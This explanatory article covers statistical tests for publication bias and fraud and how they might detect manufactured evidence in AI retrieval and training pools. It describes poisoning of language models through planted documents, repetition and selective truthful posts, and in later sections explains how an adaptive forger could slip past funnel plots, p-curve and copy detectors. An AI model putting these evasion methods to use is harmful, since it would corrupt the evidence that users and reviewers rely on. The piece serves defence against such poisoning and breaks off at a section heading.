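# Using Statistical Tests for Scientific Fraud and Publication Bias to Detect Manufactured Evidence in AI Systems

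## How evidence reaches AI systems, and what it means to test it

Chatbots, search assistants and research agents answer factual questions by drawing on text that people and, increasingly, other programs have written. The *evidence pool* of an answer is the set of documents it draws on, whether the system retrieved them when answering or its developers used them in training. The pool may include *manufactured evidence*, which means documents or data that someone produced to support a claim without making the observations they report. *Poisoning* means deliberately placing misleading documents where an AI system will retrieve them or be trained on them.

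Science has had a version of this problem for much longer. Journals publish positive or statistically significant results more often than others (publication bias). Some scientists invent data. Paper mills, which sell fabricated or low-quality papers or authorship of them, now operate on an industrial scale. In response, researchers in meta-science, the study of science itself, have built tests for the traces these practices leave in published numbers, texts and author lists. Very few people have tried these tests on the documents an AI system uses to answer a question, so most claims about how well they would work there are inferences.

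A July 2025 comment in *Nature* examined how AI could affect systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every study on a question, appraise each one and combine the results. The University of Cambridge's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* summarises the argument, made by Sam Reynolds, Lynn Dicks, Rebecca K Smith, Bill Sutherland and their co-authors. Rigorous reviews are slow and expensive, retractions are rising almost exponentially, and reviewers already cite retracted papers without noticing. Most reviews that do so still contain the error a year after someone has pointed it out. Language models could now add convincing fake manuscripts and doctored data, or "poisoned literature", faster than reviewers can sort them. The comment proposed a network of living evidence databases, in which AI tools and human overseers continuously screen studies, remove compromised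 ones and recalculate the results. *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?*, a note by one of the comment's co-authors, adds that governments should be able to build their own databases, so that nobody can erase the record unilaterally.

An AI system that answers a medical question from papers is doing the work of a systematic reviewer, often without appraising the papers as a reviewer would. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 language models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a respected non-profit that produces such reviews, and tested them on 284 questions the reviews had addressed. DeepSeek V3, among the strongest, was right 62% of the time, and every model accepted low-quality findings too readily. These models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better. Meanwhile, the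 literature has got worse. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which maintains a standard scheme for grading medical evidence, warned in August that template papers are getting through peer review and turning up in reviewers' searches, and that models trained on the same literature will pass the corruption on.

### From a document to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. The documents it searches form the retrieval corpus. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, break the process into stages. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts each document into chunks and builds an index of them. Many systems turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives,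 the system turns it into a vector q as well and scores each chunk vector e by the cosine of the angle between the two, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The system selects the highest-scoring chunks. Many systems combine this score with older keyword matching, which is more reliable for names and rare terms, and a second model may reorder the candidates. The software then pastes the selected chunks into the prompt with the user's question, and the model writes an answer. In agentic systems the model also determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so a misleading document found early can steer later searches.

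No step in this basic chain measures whether a chunk is true. A chunk scores high when it resembles the question, so a forger who can guess the question can write a chunk to match. Chunking also strips context, so the system may retrieve a claim on page four without the disclaimer on page one.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and things, each table attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government sources and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, but repetition overturned this ranking. When two social media users backed one version against a government source, the models' answers shifted toward that version by about 34 percentage points on average. When the same user's table appeared twice, they shifted by 30 points. Naming both users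 above a single copy of the table shifted them by only 6, so most of the effect came from repeating the text and very little from adding a second source. Provenance may matter even less with real web documents. Earlier work reviewed in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that model answers mostly follow whichever document fits the question best, and largely ignore the credibility cues people use.

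Training is slower and leaves less to inspect. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, and each passage shifts its parameters slightly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) planted fictional facts and found that models learned each one through many small updates, then gradually lost it unless it appeared again. Models recalled facts better when the wording varied than when one template was repeated. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models of 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, learned planted facts quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Frequency matters in larger models too. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the answers. Accuracy rose with model size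 and with the number of published works on the topic, and those two variables explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models in the main analysis.

False statements can also displace facts a model already has. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, and varied how much of that text was false. The models preferred the wrong answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the text was false, 27–33% when half was, and over 55% when nine-tenths or more was. These fractions refer only to text about those facts, not to a whole training corpus. That probably favours an attacker, since a handful of documents can be most of what exists on an obscure subject, and a small number can be enough to plant something in a model.

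Anyone with access to the logs can read the passages that a search added to the prompt, but usually nobody can say which training documents produced a given answer.

A 2024 hoax suggests that getting false evidence into AI systems can take little effort. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid skin condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), with a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher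 made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she had in mind Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. But the chatbots were repeating the claims within a few months, which makes live search at least as plausible a route, and neither article establishes which it was. A peer-reviewed journal article later cited the condition as real, which she thinks made the chatbots treat it as more credible.

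### Three ways a pool goes wrong

Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, one gets a significant result by luck, and only that team publishes. A reader who sees only that paper will wrongly conclude that the drug works, even though the paper contains no false statement. Meta-scientists built funnel plots, tests for excess significance and p-curve for cases like this, where the results are real but selectively published. Funnel plots and excess-significance tests compare the published results with the pattern expected if every result had been published. P-curve assumes that the non-significant results are missing and checks whether the p-values of the significant ones are distributed as they would be if there were no effect.

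Selection can also be deliberate. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models selections of truthful posts about real news events. Each selection hinted at a rumour that no single post established, and twelve models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. In one case the posts mentioned hostages in a café and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) studies a similar failure, in which the added documents are correct but answer a different, closely related question. The statistical tests for selection cannot help with either failure as they stand, because a news post has no effect size to plot.

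Results can also be invented, as with bixonimania. Forgers tend to imitate chance poorly, reuse templates, and refer to things that do not exist, and different tests check for each habit. Some check whether a reported average is arithmetically possible, or whether the groups in a trial are more alike than random allocation would make them. Others search for the odd phrasing of paper-mill text, or compare a paper's references and gene sequences with outside records.

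A single source can also appear to be many. *Source dependence* is the degree to which documents repeat one another or share an origin instead of reporting separate observations. Duplicate detection and analysis of networks of authors, journals and websites can help reveal it. Dependence is common and mostly innocent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and linked 18.9% of them to another outlet. This is a lower bound, because many matching articles fell outside the sample. Most of the labelled links came from wire stories, shared ownership or syndication. Flagging such links gives a more accurate count of independent sources, but it would be wrong to treat a flag as an accusation of fraud.

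The effect on models can still be large. The same team showed four models false claims, each about an invented person, first in one report and then in three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three. Phi4, a somewhat larger model, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could be due to chance. When a note explained that all the reports came from one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the false claims but also rejected the true ones, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting sources.

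A single operation can combine these faults. For example, a paper mill that sells fifty variants of one template under different names both invents results and makes one source look like many.

### The numbers behind the tests

In a hypothetical trial, 200 patients take a blood-pressure drug and 200 take a placebo, and the drug group's average reading ends 5 points lower. That difference is the *effect size*, the study's estimate of how much the drug lowers blood pressure. Another 400 patients would have given a somewhat different figure, and the *standard error* measures that uncertainty. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2, so the estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the drug did nothing, here about 0.012. By convention, researchers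 call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not indicate whether anyone collected the data honestly.

These quantities constrain one another, so a tester can check whether they are consistent. With only 50 patients per group, the standard error would be 4, and the trial would reach significance only with a difference of about 8 points. If the true effect is 5 points and journals publish only significant results, every small published trial that finds a benefit will exaggerate it. If a literature has many small trials with large effects and none with modest effects, a tester therefore has reason to suspect that some trials are missing.

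The tests have error rates of their own. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad items that a test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items it wrongly flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Neither figure is quite what the user of a test wants, which is the chance that a flagged item really is bad. That is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). It depends on a third quantity, the *base rate*, meaning the share of bad items in the pool before anyone runs the test:

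PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate looks respectable. Run on a million documents, it gives these results:

| Bad documents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
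| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

In the last row, an operator who deleted every flagged document would lose almost 50,000 sound ones to remove 90 manufactured ones. At that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009% for even half the flags to be correct. Applying a second test of the same quality to only the flagged documents in the middle row would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to about 77%, if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two tests that measure the same feature of a text will not be independent, so the gain depends on testing for different traces of manufacture.

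Real pools may differ as much as the rows of the table do. The GRADE Working Group cites an estimate that excess publications made up roughly half of the 2025 papers based on the nine most affected research datasets. Excess papers are not necessarily bad, but in a pool where bad papers are anywhere near that common, a mediocre test is worth running. The base rate also changes between the corpus and the prompt. A forged page may be one in 10,000 in the corpus but one of five chunks in the prompt, because the forger wrote it to match the question. At one in five, about 82% of the same test's flags are correct.

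### Document, source, claim or pool

The choice of what to test also determines which faults a test can find. Checking the posts in the study by Hu and colleagues one at a time will reveal nothing false, because the error lies in the connection between them. But a test of a single fabricated table can detect an impossible average.

Other patterns appear only across a source's whole output. One trial with unusually well-matched groups may be luck, but thirty from the same author are harder to attribute to chance. A test of a whole pool of studies can indicate that others are missing, but it can't identify which paper, if any, is at fault.

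The tester collects every document that supports a claim and asks where each one got the claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this into instructions for a model that grades search agents. The grader must trace each cited source to its "evidence root", such as the original interview, measurement or dataset behind it, and pass an answer only if its sources have at least two distinct roots. An article that only summarises other outlets does not add a root.

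An error rate measured at one of these levels does not hold at another. The copy detector of Metales and colleagues links 92% of lightly edited reprints to their original. But if an attacker sends out ten reprints of a lie, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and sending more reprints raises that chance. Each missed copy looks like a new source. In their simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 57% of the copied lies.

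### Four questions for every test

A test that works on clinical trials may fail on web pages for several unrelated reasons. Four questions separate them:

- What regularity does honest work produce?
- Does that regularity hold in an AI evidence pool?
- What error rates did researchers measure, and on what material?
- What does it cost a forger to imitate the regularity?

The last of these concerns the *adaptive adversary*, a forger who knows the test and changes the forged evidence to pass it. Researchers developed most meta-science tests against people who did not expect anyone to check, so a good record of catching careless fraud is little evidence that a test will catch an adaptive forger.

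Metales and colleagues also built a test for reworded copies, which plain text matching missed completely. A reporter who covers an event independently usually brings in new names, figures or witnesses, so the test measures the share of names, numbers and quotations in the later article that are absent from the earlier one. It flags the later article as a copy when that share is below 0.4. The median share was 0.68 for independent reports of the same event and 0.21 for rewrites by phi4.

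The regularity holds only partly in real news. Journalists who rework a wire story or a press release add names, and the test detected only 17% of such articles. The trial used English-language news from 2017 to 2019, so results may differ for forum posts or product pages.

On the material it was designed for, the test flagged 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the paper's authors had independently labelled as separate reporting. On a larger, noisier comparison set, the false alarm rate was 5%, almost the same as for the test in the table above.

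Imitation required only one more instruction in the forger's prompt. When phi4 was told to add three or four plausible invented details to its rewrites, the test caught 74% of them. The team then inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and used phi4 as the judge. Given every report, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the lies. Given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% of the lies spread by verbatim copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. This method can't detect two outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately, because neither has copied the other.

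## Tests for missing studies: funnel plots, excess significance and p-curve

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies of the same question, usually in an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. Publication bias pushes that average too high. Statisticians can't read unpublished studies, so they look for signs in the published ones that others are missing. Their tests need a p-value from every study, and most also need an effect size and a standard error.

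### The funnel plot and Egger's regression

A funnel plot shows each study's effect size against its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Large studies fall close to the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so a complete literature looks like an upside-down funnel. When journals don't publish non-significant results, small studies with modest or negative estimates are missing, which leaves one lower corner of the funnel empty. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) write in *Z-Curve Plot* that most meta-analyses still rely on this plot and on a regression test that Matthias Egger and colleagues published in 1997.

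Egger's test fits a straight line to two quantities calculated from each study:

effect / SE = intercept + slope × (1 / SE)

Four invented studies, in which the estimate grows as precision falls, show how it works:

| Standard error (SE) | Effect | Effect / SE | 1 / SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

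All four points lie on a line with a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of 1. Multiplying the equation by the standard error gives effect = 0.1 + 1 × SE. The slope is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. The intercept is the rate at which estimates grow as their standard errors increase, and it is zero in a symmetrical funnel. If all four studies had found an effect of 0.2, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.2. The usual precision-weighted average of the four invented studies is about 0.25, two and a half times the 0.1 that the line predicts for a very large study.

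Real studies scatter around the line, so the test checks whether the intercept is further from zero than the scatter can explain. A rule of thumb from Doucouliagos and Stanley, which *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?* (2026) applies to research on company boards, treats an intercept below 1 as little to modest bias and a significant intercept above 2 as severe. An intercept of 2 is large because it is about what selection alone produces when a drug does nothing and journals print only results that just reach significance. Every published effect is then about two standard errors from zero. The invented example falls between the two limits. Only its largest study is significant, so publishing only significant results could not have produced it.

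Asymmetry can also have innocent causes. Schneck (2017), in *Examining publication bias*, mentions small studies that enrol high-risk patients, for whom a treatment may work better. Suppose large trials in ordinary patients find an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, small trials in high-risk patients find 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, and journals publish all of them. The intercept is then 1.5, and the line predicts an effect of 0.05 for a very large study. That is below the true effect in either group, so correcting for the supposedly missing studies would make the estimate worse.

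The test can also miss real selection. If journals accept significant results in either direction and the true effect is near zero, the missing studies come from the middle of the funnel, so it stays symmetrical.

### Tests that use the significance threshold

The *test of excess significance*, which Ioannidis and Trikalinos introduced in 2007, compares the number of significant results in a literature with the number expected from its studies. The tester takes the pooled average as the true effect and calculates each study's power, its chance of reaching significance if that effect is real. If 20 studies have 40% power each, about eight should reach significance. The probability that 16 or more would is about 0.0003. If 16 did, either some nonsignificant results are missing or some researchers engaged in *p-hacking*, adjusting their analyses until they got a significant result.

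However, missing studies also inflate the pooled average, which raises the expected count of significant results and hides part of the excess. The original test also assumes that every study measures the same true effect. Newer versions allow for heterogeneity, but *Power Failure* (2026) argues that one of them treats it as extra uncertainty and so becomes too conservative to detect much bias.

The *caliper test* compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. A result is significant when its z-value, the effect divided by its standard error, is beyond 1.96. This threshold is a convention, so without selection the two counts should be about equal in a narrow band around it. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 40 or more out of 60 falling just above would be under 1%. The test doesn't require an estimate of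 the true effect. But a narrow band contains few studies, and in a wide band the counts may differ for reasons unrelated to selection.

*Selection models* compare the published results with what journals would print if they accepted non-significant findings at a lower rate. In the simplest version, the probability density of a published estimate y is proportional to

w × Normal(y; μ, SE² + τ²)

Here μ is the average true effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and w is the relative chance of publication, which is 1 for significant results and unknown for the others. Software finds the values of μ, τ and w that best fit the published results. A w of 0.5 for non-significant results means that half of them are missing.

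*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) gives an example of how missing studies inflate the success rate in a literature. Of 100 studies with 50% power, 50 reach significance. If half of the 50 nonsignificant studies go unpublished, readers find 50 successes among 75 studies, a success rate of 67% instead of 50%.

Unlike the other tests, a selection model also estimates how many studies are missing. Bartoš and Schimmack simulated a literature of 300 published estimates in which journals had favoured positive results. Their software, which averages several selection models and a regression method, detected the bias with great confidence but estimated the number of missing studies only roughly, at 868 with an interval from 399 to 2,002.

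Selection models can also give badly wrong estimates when their assumptions don't hold. When Schimmack simulated data that matched the model's assumptions and removed half of the non-significant results, the estimate of w was 0.54, close to the true value of 0.5. He then used a skewed distribution of true effects with an average of zero, and again removed half of the non-significant results, but made publication depend gradually on each study's power instead of jumping at the significance threshold. The estimate of w was 1.20, which would mean that non-significant results were more likely to be published than significant ones. The correction moved the estimated average effect from 0.13 to 0.17, further from the true average of zero.

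### How often the tests are wrong

The broadest comparison is a simulation study, *Performance of Bias-Detection Methods in Psychological Meta-Analysis* (Hong, Reed and colleagues, 2026). It tested 21 methods under 864 conditions, varying the true effect, its heterogeneity, the number of studies, and the amount of publication bias and questionable research practice. Heterogeneity mattered most because it strongly affected many methods' false positive rates. TESS, a version of the excess-significance test, did best when heterogeneity was low to moderate. When heterogeneity was high, selection models did best in small and medium-sized meta-analyses, and caliper tests did best in large ones. Egger's test and its relatives performed poorly, often with inflated false positive rates.

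Heterogeneity can produce a false positive in Egger's test. The most precise studies strongly influence the regression line, so if a few of them happen to measure a smaller true effect, the line tilts even when no studies are missing. Psychologists also tend to report effects in standard-deviation units, and the formula for the standard error of such an effect includes the effect itself, so larger effects have slightly larger standard errors even in a complete literature.

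Schneck's older simulation, which used 100 or 1,000 studies per meta-analysis, gives rates for individual tests. The table shows his estimates for studies that all measure the same effect. The detection rates are for an average amount of bias, produced by researchers who discarded failed datasets and collected new ones.

| Test | False positives, 100 studies | False positives, 1,000 studies | Sensitivity, 100 studies | Sensitivity, 1,000 studies |
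|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egger's regression | 4.9% | 4.9% | 57% | 81% |
| Excess significance | 1.0% | 1.6% | 52% | 75% |
| Caliper, 5% band | 0.8% | 3.1% | 13% | 64% |
| Caliper, 15% band | 2.8% | 7.8% | 39% | 69% |

When effects varied between studies, the excess-significance test lost about 6 points of sensitivity for every 10-point rise in I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. At an I² of 70%, which is common in psychology, it would have detected almost nothing with 100 studies. Egger's test kept its 5% false positive rate even when effects varied, unlike in Hong and colleagues' results. Schneck drew sample sizes without regard to effect size, which probably explains part of the difference. He warned that false positives would rise if researchers ran smaller studies where they expected larger effects, as they often do when they plan a study properly.

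These rates make a negative result weak evidence that a literature is unbiased. If half of all literatures are biased and Egger's test performs as it does with 100 studies, about 92% of the literatures it flags are biased, but so are 31% of those it passes. Assuming 100 studies also favors the test, since Schneck cites a review in which the median meta-analysis had 28.

In his own comparison, Schimmack ran six tests under 5,184 conditions. Each condition had at least 100 studies, and those with bias were missing 70% of their non-significant results. The tests' false positive rates mostly stayed near or below 5%, but no test reached an average sensitivity of 80%. The selection model detected bias 77% of the time with 100 studies when its assumptions held and every significant finding was real. When a fifth of the significant findings were false positives and selection was gradual, it detected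 bias only 21% of the time, even with 1,000 studies. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to detect publication bias in psychological research?*, had already found that six methods all performed poorly when effects were heterogeneous or when even a few non-significant results were published.

Schimmack concludes that meta-analysts should estimate how large bias is rather than treat it as simply present or absent, and should look at the largest amount of bias the data still allow. That seems right whatever one thinks of his preferred method, which he helped to invent.

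### P-curve and the argument over it

P-curve, which Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only results with p-values below 0.05, because publication bias may distort the record of nonsignificant results in unknown ways. When there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a value between 0.04 and 0.05 is as likely as one below 0.01. When there is an effect, they cluster near zero. P-hacking tends to produce values just below 0.05, because most people stop once they get a significant result.

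In the version that researchers now use, the tester divides each p-value by 0.05 to get a number between 0 and 1, then converts that number to a normal score (the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left). Small p-values become negative scores, and p-values near 0.05 become positive ones. The tester adds up the scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of studies. A result below about −1.64 counts as "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain the findings.

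McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, treated p-curve's method of estimating effects as a variant of a selection model that Larry Hedges proposed in 1984. They found that it performed reasonably well, but less well than Hedges's original. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) raised more serious objections in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*. They examined p-curve's tests mathematically and recommended that nobody use them in their current form.

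One of their examples has three studies with z-values of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. The scores are about −3.02, −2.21 and +2.35, and the combined p-value is 0.048, which counts as evidential value. If the last team had rounded its result to 1.96, its score would have risen to +3.76 and the combined p-value to 0.198. A score has no upper limit as a p-value approaches 0.05, so one borderline study can cancel any number of strong ones.

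Non-monotonicity means that stronger evidence can produce a weaker verdict. This can happen with p-curve because its full decision rule includes a second test that uses only p-values below 0.025. When a study's p-value falls just below 0.025, the study enters this second test as a borderline case and weakens its result. Morey and Davis-Stober constructed a set of studies in which steadily strengthening one result changed the verdict from no evidential value to evidential value, back to no evidential value, and then to evidential value again.

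They also proved that the test is *inadmissible*, meaning that some other test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. Finally, they object that people cite a significant p-curve as evidence that a whole literature is sound, when it shows only that at least one of the studies measured a real effect. Of the 270 published p-curve analyses they reviewed, 84% found evidential value.

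Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts nearly all of the critics' mathematics but disputes its importance, arguing that their examples are unrealistic. In his simulations of about ten studies each, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened p-curve's combined result in only 0.2–2.8% of runs. A study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. Even when he added a study at 0.04988, p-curve's power fell by at most 5 percentage points. The p-curve app also shows users how the verdict changes when they leave out the most extreme values. On inadmissibility, he reports that the largest loss of power he and his colleagues had seen when they adopted this way of combining p-values was 2%.

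Simonsohn prefers the current method to Fisher's method, which p-curve used originally. Fisher's method adds logarithms of the p-values and can reach significance on a single extreme result. That result may come from an error or from fraud, so he would rather rely on several moderately strong ones. In his example, one study has p = 0.000001 and four have p = 0.045. Fisher's method gives p = 0.012 and the current method gives p = 0.68. For five studies at p = 0.01, Fisher's method gives p = 0.097 and the current method gives p = 0.03.

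For ordinary meta-analysis, Simonsohn has the stronger argument about borderline cases, because how often a tool fails matters more than whether someone can construct a failure. His defence is weaker on heterogeneity. P-curve also estimates the average power of a set of studies, and Morey and Davis-Stober give a case in which the true average is 66% but the estimate converges on 87% as studies are added. Simonsohn attributes such errors to a few studies with extremely high power and says he published a similar case in 2018. But *is z curve just another p curve* (2026) reports a large error on real data. In a well-known project that repeated psychology experiments, p-curve's estimate implied that 91% of the repeats would succeed, and 36% did.

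Simonsohn's rates describe how often awkward p-values occur by chance, but a forger can choose the p-value of an invented study. A forger can discredit a sound literature by planting one result at z = 1.96. To support a literature that lacks real evidence, a forger can plant one result with an extremely small p-value if the tester uses Fisher's method, or five moderately strong results if the tester doesn't. Repeating the test with each study left out in turn would expose a single planted result but would do little against five.

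The dispute also extended to who should check such tools. Morey urged people to stop using forensic methods that statisticians had not properly vetted. Lakens (2025), in *Why we should stop using statistical techniques*, called this idea extremely dangerous for science.

### Z-curve

Z-curve also works from significant results, but it produces an estimate rather than a yes-or-no answer like p-curve's. It treats the z-values as a mixture of bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 6, and finds the mixture that best fits the values above 1.96. Extending this mixture below 1.96 estimates how many non-significant results there should have been. The user then compares the share of published results that are significant with the share the mixture predicts. Z-curve can combine studies of different questions, which would make little sense on a funnel plot.

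The dispute is about how well the missing results can be reconstructed from the published ones. The statistician Erik van Zwet argued in *concerns about the z curve method* (2026) that such calculations are unstable even with complete data and much worse with only the significant results. In some of his simulations, described in *More concerns about the z-curve method* (2026), the method's confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Schimmack replied that the examples were unrealistic, and suggested not using the interval when the fitted curve slopes upward at 1.96. *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) adds that the criticism does not affect z-curve's other main estimate, the average power of the published significant results.

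In Schimmack's large simulation, z-curve's intervals for the amount of missing research contained the true value 97% of the time, while the selection model's did so only about half the time. He concedes that z-curve can understate bias if journals also prefer significant results with larger effects.

Estimates of how many results are missing can depend heavily on the method. Schimmack reanalysed 862 results on social priming, the once-popular idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour without their noticing. According to the selection model's interval, at most 49% of the non-significant results in the expected direction were missing. Z-curve's interval went up to 86%, which leaves the average effect anywhere between 0.07 and 0.37.

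### What carries over to an AI evidence pool

These error rates come from simulated meta-analyses, not from documents that an AI system retrieved. Most web text has no effect sizes to test, and even if it did, averaging estimates of different things would be meaningless.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, analysed 326,060 z-values from abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, so an operator whose system searches such a database could run a caliper test on all of it. The test would probably find selection. The system would then have reason to hedge its answers, but the test wouldn't show which ones are wrong.

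These tests are much harder to apply to the documents behind one answer. A system that puts five or ten chunks in a prompt has far fewer studies than any of the tests needs. The retriever can also bias the sample. If abstracts that report an effect resemble the question more closely than abstracts that report none, the retrieved set will contain too many studies that report an effect, even when the literature is complete. The operator would do better to extract every relevant study in the corpus and test those.

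These tests also assume that each result is independent, so duplicates have to be removed before running them. In p-curve, a single study with p = 0.01 gives a combined p-value of 0.20, which is far too high to indicate evidential value. If the same result appears in a preprint, a journal article, a press release and a blog post, and the software counts it four times, the combined p-value falls to 0.046.

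Automated screening of many literatures would also produce more false alarms. Schneck describes an earlier case of this problem, in which critics objected that Gregory Francis's exploratory use of the excess-significance test on individual papers inflated the false positive rate. Ioannidis replied that the test is conservative if the tester fixes the question in advance and has many independent results.

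The larger limitation is that these tests detect selection, and a forger can invent results without selecting among them. Suppose the forger chooses a false effect of 0.4 and a plausible range of sample sizes, then uses a few lines of code to draw each study's estimate at random around 0.4 with the right standard error. The funnel plot is symmetrical, the number of significant results matches what the studies' power predicts, the z-values show no jump at 1.96, and p-curve indicates strong evidential value. A cruder forger who makes every invented study small and significant is more likely to be caught, because honest large studies that found no effect would sit at the top of the funnel and make it visibly lopsided.

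When a pool includes honest studies, invented ones may still be detectable because their results form a separate cluster. For example, a pool might contain ten honest studies of a treatment that does nothing and ten invented ones centred on 0.4, all with a standard error of 0.1. The pooled average is 0.2. If that were the true effect, about ten of the twenty studies should be significant, and about ten would be, so the excess-significance test would not flag the pool. The two clusters do show up in Cochran's Q, a measure of heterogeneity that adds up the studies' squared distances from the average, counted in standard errors. Q would be about 99 here, compared with about 19 expected if all twenty studies estimated the same effect.

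A split like that doesn't prove forgery or show which cluster is false. Honest studies can also split this way because their doses, patients and methods differ. But the split gives the tester a reason to check whether the clusters also differ in other ways, such as their authors, publishers or dates.

A forger who knows about this check can invent smaller effects. If the invented studies were centred on 0.1, Q would be about 24, well within the range of chance, but the pooled average would move only from 0 to 0.05. The honest studies therefore limit how far a forger can shift the conclusion unnoticed, but this limit weakens as the share of invented studies grows. If 18 of the 20 studies are invented and centred on 0.4, the average is 0.36 and the two honest studies look like outliers.

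A forger can exploit Egger's test by inventing very large studies. Suppose the honest studies have about 100 patients each and find no effect, and the forger gives each invented study 1,600 patients and an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The standard errors are about 0.2 for the honest studies and 0.05 for the invented ones, so Egger's regression line has an intercept of about −2.7 and a slope of 0.53. A careful tester would notice that the larger studies show the larger effect, the reverse of what publication bias usually produces. A program that took the slope as the corrected effect would report 0.53, more than the forger claimed, because the method assumes that the largest studies are the most trustworthy.

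Of the ways to manipulate an evidence pool, these tests are therefore best suited to detecting deliberate selection, in which someone fills a corpus with genuine but favourable trials and leaves out the rest. Even an unmanipulated literature can mislead a retrieval agent in this way, because journals have already selected which trials to publish. But an operator with a selective corpus can often find the omitted trials by searching an independent collection, whereas a meta-analyst has to infer that unpublished trials are missing from the shape of a funnel plot.

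## A medical search agent that grew more wrong as it read more

In *When More Evidence Hurts*, Sun and Guo (2026) measured how journals' preference for positive results affects the answers of an agent that searches medical papers. They took questions from Cochrane reviews about whether a treatment improves an outcome, and used each review's conclusion as the correct answer. Their main test had 140 questions, 70 about treatments that work and 70 about treatments with no effect. They analysed 32 questions about harmful treatments separately, because abstracts rarely explain harms well enough for the agent to answer.

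The agent takes up to 20 steps per question. At each step it retrieves a batch of abstracts from PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers, and extracts claims such as "zinc shortens colds". It stores each claim as a link in a graph, with a direction (beneficial, harmful or neutral) and a confidence between 0 and 1. When another abstract supports the same link, the confidence rises by a rule called noisy-OR:

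new confidence = 1 − (1 − old confidence) × (1 − confidence of the new report)

Two reports with a confidence of 0.6 each combine to give 0.84, and a third raises it to 0.94. A contrary report creates a separate link and doesn't lower the first link's confidence. The agent then weighs the five strongest chains of one or two links between the treatment and the outcome, and calculates a probability for each answer.

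Sun and Guo ran every question to full depth and recorded each step. They then applied each stopping rule to the same recordings.

### Why a bigger vote can be a worse one

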